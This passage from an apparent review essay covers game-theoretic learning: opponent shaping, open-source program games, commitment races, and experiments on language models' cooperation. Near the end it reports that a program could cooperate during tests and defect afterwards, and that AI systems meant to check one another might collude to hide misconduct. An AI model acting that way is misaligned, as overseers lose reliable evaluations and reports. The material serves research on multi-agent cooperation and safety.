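Here δ and η are the two learners' step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure the effect of small changes in θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second term multiplies how much a change in the rival would help the learner by how much the learner can alter the direction of that change. This is opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent will learn.

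The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose each act of cooperation costs an agent 1 and earns the other 3. The rival cooperates in a fraction b of rounds, and the learner returns a fraction r of that cooperation. The learner's payoff is 3b − rb, and the rival's is 3rb − b. If b is 0.5 and r is 0.2, raising r changes a naive learner's payoff at a rate of −0.5, so it returns less cooperation. The rival also learns to cooperate less, because it gets too little back. A LOLA learner takes into account that raising r would make the rival's next step more cooperative. With η at 0.1, this adds 0.1 × (3 − 0.2) × 3 = 0.84, for a total of +0.34. The LOLA learner therefore returns more cooperation, although doing so would lower its payoff if the rival never changed.

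Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player lost 1 when both cooperated and 2 when both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round because they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and most of them learned tit for tat.

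LOLA needs access to the rival's parameters, which real rivals usually hide. In a harder game, two agents, one red and one blue, collected red and blue coins. An agent gained 1 point for any coin it took, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate the parameters from each other's behaviour.

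### Modelling a rival that is modelling you

If one agent can gain by anticipating naive learning, another might gain by anticipating LOLA. Foerster and colleagues therefore built second-order LOLA, which assumes that the rival is itself a LOLA learner. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Learner | Score against a naive learner | Score against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
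| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's score whichever rival it faces, but adding a further step of anticipation lowers it, so agents in this game have no reason to go beyond one step. Naive learners also score higher against a LOLA learner than against each other, though not as high as the LOLA learner that is shaping them. Foerster and colleagues warn that a rival using a broader search, instead of following gradients, might still be able to exploit LOLA.

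When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games (2018)* traces some of LOLA's failures to this mistake, which leads both agents to push ahead because each expects the other to give way. In the Tandem game, a standard test of this problem, each agent picks a number, gains twice that number, and loses the square of the sum of both numbers. Naive learners that start with equal numbers stop at 0.5 each and net nothing. Two LOLA learners that each expect the other to take a learning step of size 0.1 stop at about 0.66 each, and both net −0.41.

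Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) asked in *COLA* whether better predictions would solve this. They first tried higher orders of LOLA, in which each learner models a rival that models it, and so on, much like level-k reasoning applied to learning instead of single moves. With small steps, the predictions eventually settle and become consistent, meaning that each learner correctly anticipates the other's update, but with large steps they can diverge. For example, if both agents in the Tandem game start at 0 and the step size is 1, a naive learner raises its number by 2, and the first three orders of LOLA raise it by 6, 14 and 30.

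Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, avoids this regress by training neural networks to find a pair of update rules, each of which correctly accounts for the other. COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect when the steps were small, but with large steps it learned a noisy strategy resembling tit for tat and earned close to the best possible total. It also did well in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose heavily if neither swerves. The original form of LOLA crashed, while COLA swerved when the steps were large.

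An agent can correctly predict how its rival will respond and still overreach, because the rival is trying to influence it in the same way. Willi and colleagues prove that even consistent learners can abandon stable outcomes in the Tandem game, a failure researchers had suspected was caused by inconsistency.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

LOLA calculates the rival's next update. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from observing the rival's real updates. An M-FOS agent plays a series of games against a rival that learns between them, and its reward is the total over the series. Without knowing how the rival learns, the agent can find out by trial and error that accepting a lower reward in the first game leads to higher rewards in later ones.

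Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* and used it to explain how cooperation arises. They call an agent learning-aware if it takes into account that others are learning. In their analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learning-aware agent learned to extort a naive learner, even when the learning-aware agent started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion then played each other, both became cooperative.

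This is surprising, because fixed extortioners earn only the payoff for mutual defection when they play each other. But an extortioner's strategy modestly rewards cooperation, so a rival that can still learn has a reason to cooperate more. When two extortioners that can still learn play each other, neither can get the large share it got from naive learners, and each gains by moving away from extortion towards cooperation.

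Learning-aware agents that trained only with one another stayed in mutual defection. An agent that always defects offers its rival no reward for cooperating, so neither gains by changing first. Naive learners break this deadlock because a learning-aware agent can watch them change in response to its behaviour. Training with naive learners moves it from defection towards extortion, and training with other learning-aware agents moves it from there towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents needed both kinds of partner to learn to cooperate. In the mixed group, mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

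The same explanation shows why LOLA learners can become worse at cooperating when they look further ahead. A LOLA learner models its rival as a naive learner. If it looks only a few updates ahead, the modeled rival still behaves much like the real one, another LOLA learner, so the agent is under both kinds of pressure at once. If it looks many updates ahead, the modeled rival behaves less like the real one, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that pairs of LOLA learners with a long look-ahead scored poorly because each was trying to extort the other.

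These results came from exact calculations. To get them from actual play, Meulemans and colleagues had to correct how much credit an action gets for its later effects. A naive learner usually updates after a batch of parallel games. One action has only a small influence on that update, but the update affects every later game in the batch. M-FOS gave too much weight to the current game, and when the researchers used its rule to train networks with long memories, the whole group defected. With the corrected rule, learning-aware agents cooperated with one another. They encouraged naive learners to cooperate early in a series of games, then exploited them towards the end.

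The method also worked in a game where two players gather apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and can briefly freeze the other with a beam. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with one another than agents trained by other methods did, and used the beam less. They got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, but these partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

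### One agent in both roles

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid training a separate group of naive learners, which is awkward. Training changes the agents' parameters between games. Within a game, the parameters stay fixed, but the agents adapt to what they have seen so far through in-context learning, much as a language model adapts to its prompt. The same agent can therefore be the naive learner within a game and the learning-aware one across games.

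Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players with random strategies. The simple players cooperated with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the agents weren't told who they were playing. To do well against such varied opponents, they had to work out how each one behaved and adapt during the game. With this mix of opponents, the learning agents learned to cooperate with one another.

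Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random players, and it learned to find a good reply within a single game. They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

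Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed either of two conditions. Agents that trained only with other learners ended up defecting. So did agents that trained with the full mixture but received information identifying their opponent at the start of each game. With that information, agents no longer had to adapt to their opponent's behaviour during the game, so their rivals had no learning process to influence.

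The final stage was less reliable with A2C, a standard learning method, than with the new method that Weis and colleagues designed. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting conditions. A2C did lead to cooperation in the full mixture. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large AI models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. But their agents were small networks playing a game with two players and two moves, and the half-and-half mixture ensured that they kept meeting unfamiliar opponents. Varied training data may not give a large model any reason to learn how its behaviour changes others.

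### Whether the rivals must be evenly matched

Learning-aware agents that reach an equal split have similar abilities to influence each other. Against naive learners, the same agents take a larger share. Training therefore needs unequal partners to move agents away from defection, but agents will settle on cooperation instead of extortion only if their rival can influence them in return.

Shaping can leave the weaker side better off than no shaping at all, even when the outcome is unequal. The naive learner that scored −1.54 against LOLA would have scored −1.99 against another naive learner. Press and Dyson's cooperative victim gets 1.91, which is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection but worse than the 3 it would get from a fair partner. Whether extortion harms a learner therefore depends on the outcome it would otherwise have reached.

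General ability also matters less than who adapts to whom. The extortioner in Press and Dyson's example is a table of four probabilities, yet it can exploit a rival with a far better memory. The hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation won because they evolved slowly. A highly capable agent that adjusts to whatever raises its score could therefore be at a disadvantage against a simple one that won't change. To avoid this, the capable agent would need to recognise the extortion and give up some immediate reward, which a learner that only improves its own score step by step can't do.

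### The case against designing agents as if they acted alone

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argued in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026) that most AI research makes the naive learner's mistake on a larger scale. Developers train a system on fixed data, adjust it with a fixed reward measure, and test it on fixed benchmarks, none of which respond to the system. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other programs do respond, so the patterns it learned may stop holding. Trivedi and colleagues say such a system undermines itself, because the harder it exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour.

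Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI services that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are listed as fully booked. Diners end up worse off even though every program has done its job. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its instructions isn't enough, because a group of systems that all do so can still settle into a bad equilibrium.

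Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a very capable system may fail to predict how everyone else will adapt. A new system creates situations with no precedent in its data, people may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them, and the number of possible combined responses soon becomes unmanageable. Trivedi and colleagues add that even perfect prediction would not make it legitimate for a system to impose an outcome on people who want a say in it.

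Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition can weed out uncooperative systems, as critics might expect, only if those systems deal repeatedly with identifiable partners. They note that AI systems can be anonymous and that developers can retrain them or release them under another name. The experiments with learning agents support this argument, since LOLA and its successors all reached cooperation in games that two players repeated many times. None of these results shows that agents would cooperate with strangers they never meet again.

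Extortion is a problem for the claim that exploitation undermines itself. An extortioner profits because its rival adapts, and it profits more when the rival adapts better. A system that anticipates other agents' responses can thus benefit from them, although those responses defeat a system that ignores them. Designing agents to account for others' learning could therefore produce better manipulators as well as better partners.

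The A2C agents also complicate the claim about design. Each maximised its own reward and treated the others as part of its environment, the approach that Trivedi and colleagues criticise, yet these agents learned to cooperate when they trained with a suitable mixture of opponents. Their training partners mattered more than whether the learning rule explicitly represented other learners. This is compatible with one of Trivedi and colleagues' main proposals, to test systems against counterparts that adapt to them. They acknowledge that the results would depend on how those counterparts learn and how deeply they model the system being tested. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, the same learning method led to cooperation with one set of partners and defection with another, so a test with only one kind of counterpart could easily mislead.

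## Gaining by limiting or revealing one's own reasoning

Press and Dyson's extortioner did well because it followed a fixed rule while its rival adapted. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their options, because this changes what the other side can hope for.

Suppose one of the two drivers in the snowdrift game throws his shovel into a ravine while the other watches. She can now shovel alone and get 20, or stay stuck all night and get 0. She shovels, and he gets 50 instead of the 35 he would have got by sharing the work. This works only if she sees him do it. If he knew her eyes were shut, he would have no reason to throw the shovel away, so being unable to notice a threat can protect a person from it.

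Being unable to calculate or remember can have the same effect as losing a shovel.

### When the weaker calculator wins

Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), studied a repeated game between a player with unlimited powers of calculation and a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies the machine's move, and the unlimited player's move determines the next state. Gilboa and Samet assume that the machine can get from any state to any other, so experimenting can't permanently harm the unlimited player. That player can therefore experiment until it understands the machine, then play the best reply for the rest of the game. In a very long game, this is the best strategy whatever the machine is.

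Whoever chooses the machine can take advantage of this. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 50 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 75. A machine with five states can cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as its opponent always cooperates. If the opponent ever defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated twice in a row. The opponent loses more from each defection than it gains, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round. It then averages 33 a round, and the machine averages 58.

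Gilboa and Samet describe this as blackmail and call it the tyranny of the weak. It works only if the two players share some interests. In a zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold the machine to the payoff it can guarantee itself. In matching pennies, for example, a player who has worked out how the machine plays can predict every move and win every round.

### Too little memory to cheat at the end

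If two players know they will meet exactly 100 times, cooperation normally unravels from the last round back to the first. But a player needs memory to know which round is the last. Suppose both players are machines that cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, which takes only two states. The only way to do better against such a machine than by always cooperating is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 75 + 25, the same as the 50 + 50 from cooperating in both, and defecting any earlier earns less than always cooperating.

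While both players cooperate, a machine receives the same input every round. If it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it will repeat the same loop and never defect. Cooperating 99 times and then defecting therefore takes 100 states. If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can gain by abandoning cooperation.

The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is possible even when the limits on memory are very large. His later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* allows one player's memory to grow as fast as any fixed power of the number of rounds, such as the square or the cube. Roughly, cooperating requires the players to follow a complicated sequence of moves that works like a password, and storing it uses up the memory they would need to count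 the rounds.

A player can also benefit if its rival merely suspects that it doesn't calculate, an idea that David Kreps and colleagues developed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). Suppose your opponent in the 100-round game either plays tit for tat mechanically or always defects. If you cooperate until the opponent defects, and defect in the last round anyway, you earn 25 less than you would by always defecting if the opponent is a defector, and 2,475 more if it plays tit for tat. So cooperating at first is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the opponent is mechanical. Knowing this, a player who calculates perfectly has a reason to behave like a mechanical one for most of the game.

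This kind of cooperation may not last when strategies evolve. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar simulated evolving populations that played a game of known length. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but exploiters eventually wiped it out. Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to its limited set of strategies.

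### Cooperating without looking

People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game in which an envelope contains the payoff the first player would get by defecting. She can open it before she decides whether to cooperate, and the second player sees whether she does. After her move, he leaves or stays. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

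Suppose w is 0.9 and she earns 10 each time she cooperates, so a lasting relationship is worth 100 to her. Defecting usually earns her 20, but one time in ten it earns her 500. He gains 10 when she cooperates and loses 100 when she defects. If she looks and finds 500, she gains more by defecting. He loses 1 a round on average with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so he does best to leave as soon as he sees her look. If she doesn't look, defecting would earn her 68 on average, less than the 100 she would give up, so he can rely on her even when the envelope contains 500.

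In general, let a be her payoff from cooperating, and let defection earn her c_l with probability p and c_h otherwise. Not looking makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail if

$$p\,c_l+(1-p)\,c_h\ \le\ \frac{a}{1-w}\ <\ c_h.$$

In theory, cooperation without looking requires the average temptation to be small enough to resist and the largest to be too big to resist. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that learned or evolved, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of the parameter a. Cooperation without looking emerged under the conditions where the theory allows it, but populations in which the first player always defects and the second always leaves were also stable.

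The arrangement fails if she can look in secret. She could then cooperate while the temptation was low, take the 500 when it came, and earn about 310 in all, three times what she would earn by not looking. Hoffman and colleagues point out that deliberation is often visible, because people who weigh a decision respond more slowly and their pupils widen. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar argument for people who meet only once, where not looking makes someone a more attractive partner.

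Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one experiment, participants chose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others and were in fact more trustworthy.

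This result may not be reliable. FORRT's entry on the study in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), which it records as failed. The envelope game shows how uncalculating cooperation could benefit the people who cooperate, but the evidence that people use it as a signal is weak.

A signal of trustworthiness may also be wasteful. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) models people who contribute to a shared project to show that they are patient enough to repay trust later. Whether this works depends on how much they give up, not on how much others gain, so a display of loyalty that demands sacrifice but helps nobody can work just as well.

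### Programs that read each other's code

Two computer programs could reveal how they reach decisions by exchanging their code before they play a game. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe Tennenholtz's main example, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, they earn 50 each. If one player submits it and the other submits anything else, it defects and the other player earns at most 25.

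Cooperation breaks easily when a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that such a program defects against a copy with one extra comment in its code, although comments don't affect what a program does. If two firms bought equally cooperative programs of this kind from different suppliers, the programs would defect against each other.

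Readable code doesn't make cooperation fair, either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The 58–33 split that the five-state machine extracted is one such outcome. If a program's code shows that it will accept anything above 25, a rival that reads the code has little reason to offer much more.

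### One match, step by step

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Their program cooperates if it finds one. When the program plays a copy of itself, this seems to create an endless regress, because each copy's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that both copies cooperate.

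The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will, so both cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate. But that is L itself, so these steps amount to a proof of L.
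4. Since L does have a proof, steps 1 and 2 now apply without any supposition, and both programs cooperate.

A program with limited resources can find this argument without any insight, by searching through every proof up to some length. Critch extended Löb's theorem to show that two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough. Against an opponent that always defects, the search fails and the program defects too, because a sound system of logic can't prove a false statement. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit it.

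Another program cooperates unless there is a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although its rule may seem friendlier. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

Duclaux and colleagues also settled the open question of what happens when the trusting program meets the cautious one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The cautious program must be the one that defects, because nothing can exploit it, and the trusting program cooperates. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so each makes its default move.

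A program can also run its opponent's code instead of proving things about it. But if two programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its move. When two copies meet, the simulations go on until one of them cooperates outright, after 19 nested simulations on average. Each simulation above it then copies that move in turn, so both real programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation 5% of the time and averages 27.5, far less than the 50 it would get by cooperating.

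Duclaux and colleagues put eight programs, including the cautious and the trusting one, into a population where successful programs spread. In their main analysis, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. The cautious program appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, often alongside programs that would be easy to exploit on their own. The outcomes of two matches depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

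### What language models write

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

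Two copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, then each wrote a program to play against the other's. The programs read each other's code and played ten rounds, and each copy could revise its program after seeing its opponent's. This happened ten times in each run. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

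These instructions largely determined what the model wrote. The cooperative copies mostly wrote defences against exploitation. The deceptive copies made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Copies told only to maximise their payoff mixed attack and defence. Every type did best against the cooperative copies, which lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

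Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, where players lose points if a rival takes coins of their colour, copies that only maximised their payoff took over. The difference may be because tit for tat is a simple and effective way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and the coin game has no equally simple equivalent.

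The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first meeting, then responded increasingly to the opponent's earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. The copies could therefore have cooperated through ordinary reciprocity, which makes it hard to tell how much the readable code contributed.

### Seeing only part of a rival

Real systems are rarely as easy to read as these programs. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and a company that runs one usually lets outsiders see only its answers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated programs that receive a probability for each program they might be facing. When programs required at least 80% confidence that their partner was suitable, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome if signals removed 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent.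 At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly. Because the simulation had just eight possible programs, little can be inferred about real systems from the exact thresholds.

A more general theorem from the same work shows that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, transparency makes no difference, and (leaving aside random choices) the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a system on sample cases, because a program that recognises the tests can cooperate during them and defect afterwards.

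Another approach is to tell agents how similar they are. If your opponent is likely to make the same choice as you, cooperating may look better. Suppose you both intend to defect, and there is a probability b that your opponent would switch if you did. Switching then earns 50b on average, compared with 25 for defecting, so it looks worthwhile if b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because your choice may be evidence about your opponent's choice without affecting it.

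Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. Each of these rates comes from only ten decisions.

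The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were just random noise, and models that judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning systematically rated each other as highly similar. A rival might be able to exploit such a model just by persuading it that they think alike.

Cooperation between programs can also harm people. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems whose job is to check one another. If two such systems agree not to report each other's misconduct, their cooperation is collusion, and letting them see less of each other's workings may be safer.

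### The race to commit first

Commitment itself can start an arms race. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent backs down once it learns of a rival's commitment, even if the rival made it to exploit others. Each agent therefore wants to commit as early as possible, and agents that commit too early may make demands that are disastrous in combination. An agent may even prefer to stop thinking and commit before it learns something that would make it back down, whereas in most of the contests described so far, it helped to know more about a rival.

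In the snowdrift game, the option to commit doesn't resolve who clears the road. If both drivers throw away their shovels, both are stuck, and if only one does, the other has to clear the road alone. Throwing away the shovel has the same payoffs as sitting in the car in the original game, so the drivers face the same problem one step earlier. In the stable mixture, three drivers in seven throw away their shovels, and 18% of pairs are stranded.

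A driver could deter others from throwing away their shovels by making it known that she will never shovel for anyone who does. She would lose 20 whenever someone tested her, but if people believed her, nobody would have a reason to test her. However, her policy is also a commitment, and it works only if the other driver learns of it before he acts.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed that agents avoid simulating their rivals until they have made their own commitments. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

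### Making failure less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer accept that such clashes may happen and try to make them less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have turned out, so there is no need to predict the outcome. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people should play chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play chicken, which the theory may not predict.

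Making the worst outcome less bad can backfire. Suppose the drivers send programs to bargain for them, and a tow truck ensures that each driver gets 10 instead of 0 if both programs refuse to shovel. Refusing becomes less risky, so the share of programs that refuse rises from 43% to 60%, and the average payoff falls from 28.6 to 26.

In the safe version, both programs choose exactly as they would if there were no tow truck. They then refuse as often as before, but stranded drivers get 10, and the average payoff rises to 30.4. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method, renegotiation, in which programs first work out what they would do by default and then, if the result is wasteful, switch to one that is better for both.

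Safe Pareto improvements don't settle which driver has to shovel, and they don't remove the reason to commit first. Someone also has to check the programs. If everyone else's program ignores the tow truck, a driver whose program secretly accounts for it can always refuse and average 32.9, more than the honest programs' 30.4. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the game, which may be easier to arrange than letting rivals read the code in advance. But the players must still be around, and within reach of a penalty, when the check happens.

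## Do better reasoners cooperate less? Experiments with people and language models

In theory, the effect of better reasoning on cooperation depends on the game. In the contest for a prize of 100, a player who thinks carefully has reason to spend if the players meet only once, but to hold back if they expect to meet often enough. Researchers can test this on people by rushing them or measuring their intelligence, and on language models by making them reason for longer before they answer.

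### Hasty people and clever groups

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak had people play a public goods game, in which four people each decide how much of their money to put into a shared project, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally. Someone who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, yet all four double their money if everyone puts in everything. People who decided quickly contributed more than people who took longer. Rand and colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become greedier when they reflect.

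That conclusion has not held up well. People who decide quickly may differ in other ways from people who decide slowly, so Rand and colleagues also told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication of this experiment by 21 laboratories. With everyone included, time pressure made practically no difference (−0.37 percentage points). About two-thirds of the rushed participants had missed the deadline. When people who broke the time limits were excluded, as in the original analysis, the rushed group contributed about 10 points more. But people who can answer within ten seconds may be the ones who would have contributed more anyway, so this gap doesn't show that time pressure increased contributions.

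Pooling many experiments hasn't settled whether thinking makes people less cooperative. In 2016 Rand combined 67 studies and found about 17% more cooperation when researchers encouraged intuition, but only in games where cooperating couldn't benefit the player later. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments and found a weaker effect, which disappeared when they left out six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion. The evidence that thinking makes people selfish is therefore about as weak as the evidence that they use uncalculating cooperation as a signal.

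Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied ability instead of haste in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave participants a test of pattern puzzles and put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups. Within each group, pairs played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and a random draw after each round decided whether they would continue. The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the high scorers came to cooperate much more. Intelligence had a strong effect when betrayal brought a gain now and a larger loss later. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

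The public goods game shows how both patterns could be real. Suppose each of four players starts a round with 100 points and contributes either all of them or none. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200. A player who withholds while the others contribute gets 250, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 100. Withholding always brings an extra 50 points in a single round. But if the others respond by never contributing again, withholding pays only when each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. A player who can work this out has a reason to withhold in a one-round game and to contribute in a long one.

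This doesn't fully reconcile the experiments, because time to think isn't the same as ability. Proto and colleagues' high scorers also played only with one another, so their success shows what a clever group can do. A clever player among less clever ones might do better by exploiting them.

### Reasoning models that gave less

Early language models were surprisingly generous in such games. A reasoning model is one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with their makers' ordinary models, in a public goods game with these payoffs and a prisoner's dilemma. Each model played each game once in each of 100 trials:

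| Model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every model family, but models from different companies also differed in how much they cooperated. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without a chain of thought, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with one. Because o1 and GPT-4o were trained differently, we can't attribute the gap between them to reasoning alone.

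A fairer test changes the amount of reasoning but keeps the model the same. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which the rules of the game didn't require. Some of the decline may therefore come from what the model thought about rather than how long it thought. Extended thinking, which let Claude reason in its own way, lowered its cooperation by only 4 to 6 points.

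It's also debatable whether the reasoning models did anything wrong. The prompt didn't tell them what to aim for, and in a single game with strangers, a player who wants as many points as possible should withhold. The repeated version is stronger evidence of a failure. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. The models didn't know how many rounds there would be, but after each one they learned that they would play again with the same group. Groups of o1 still contributed only about 20% of the time, and their earnings averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

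### When agents can punish each other

People often sustain cooperation in public goods games by punishing those who don't contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models this option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

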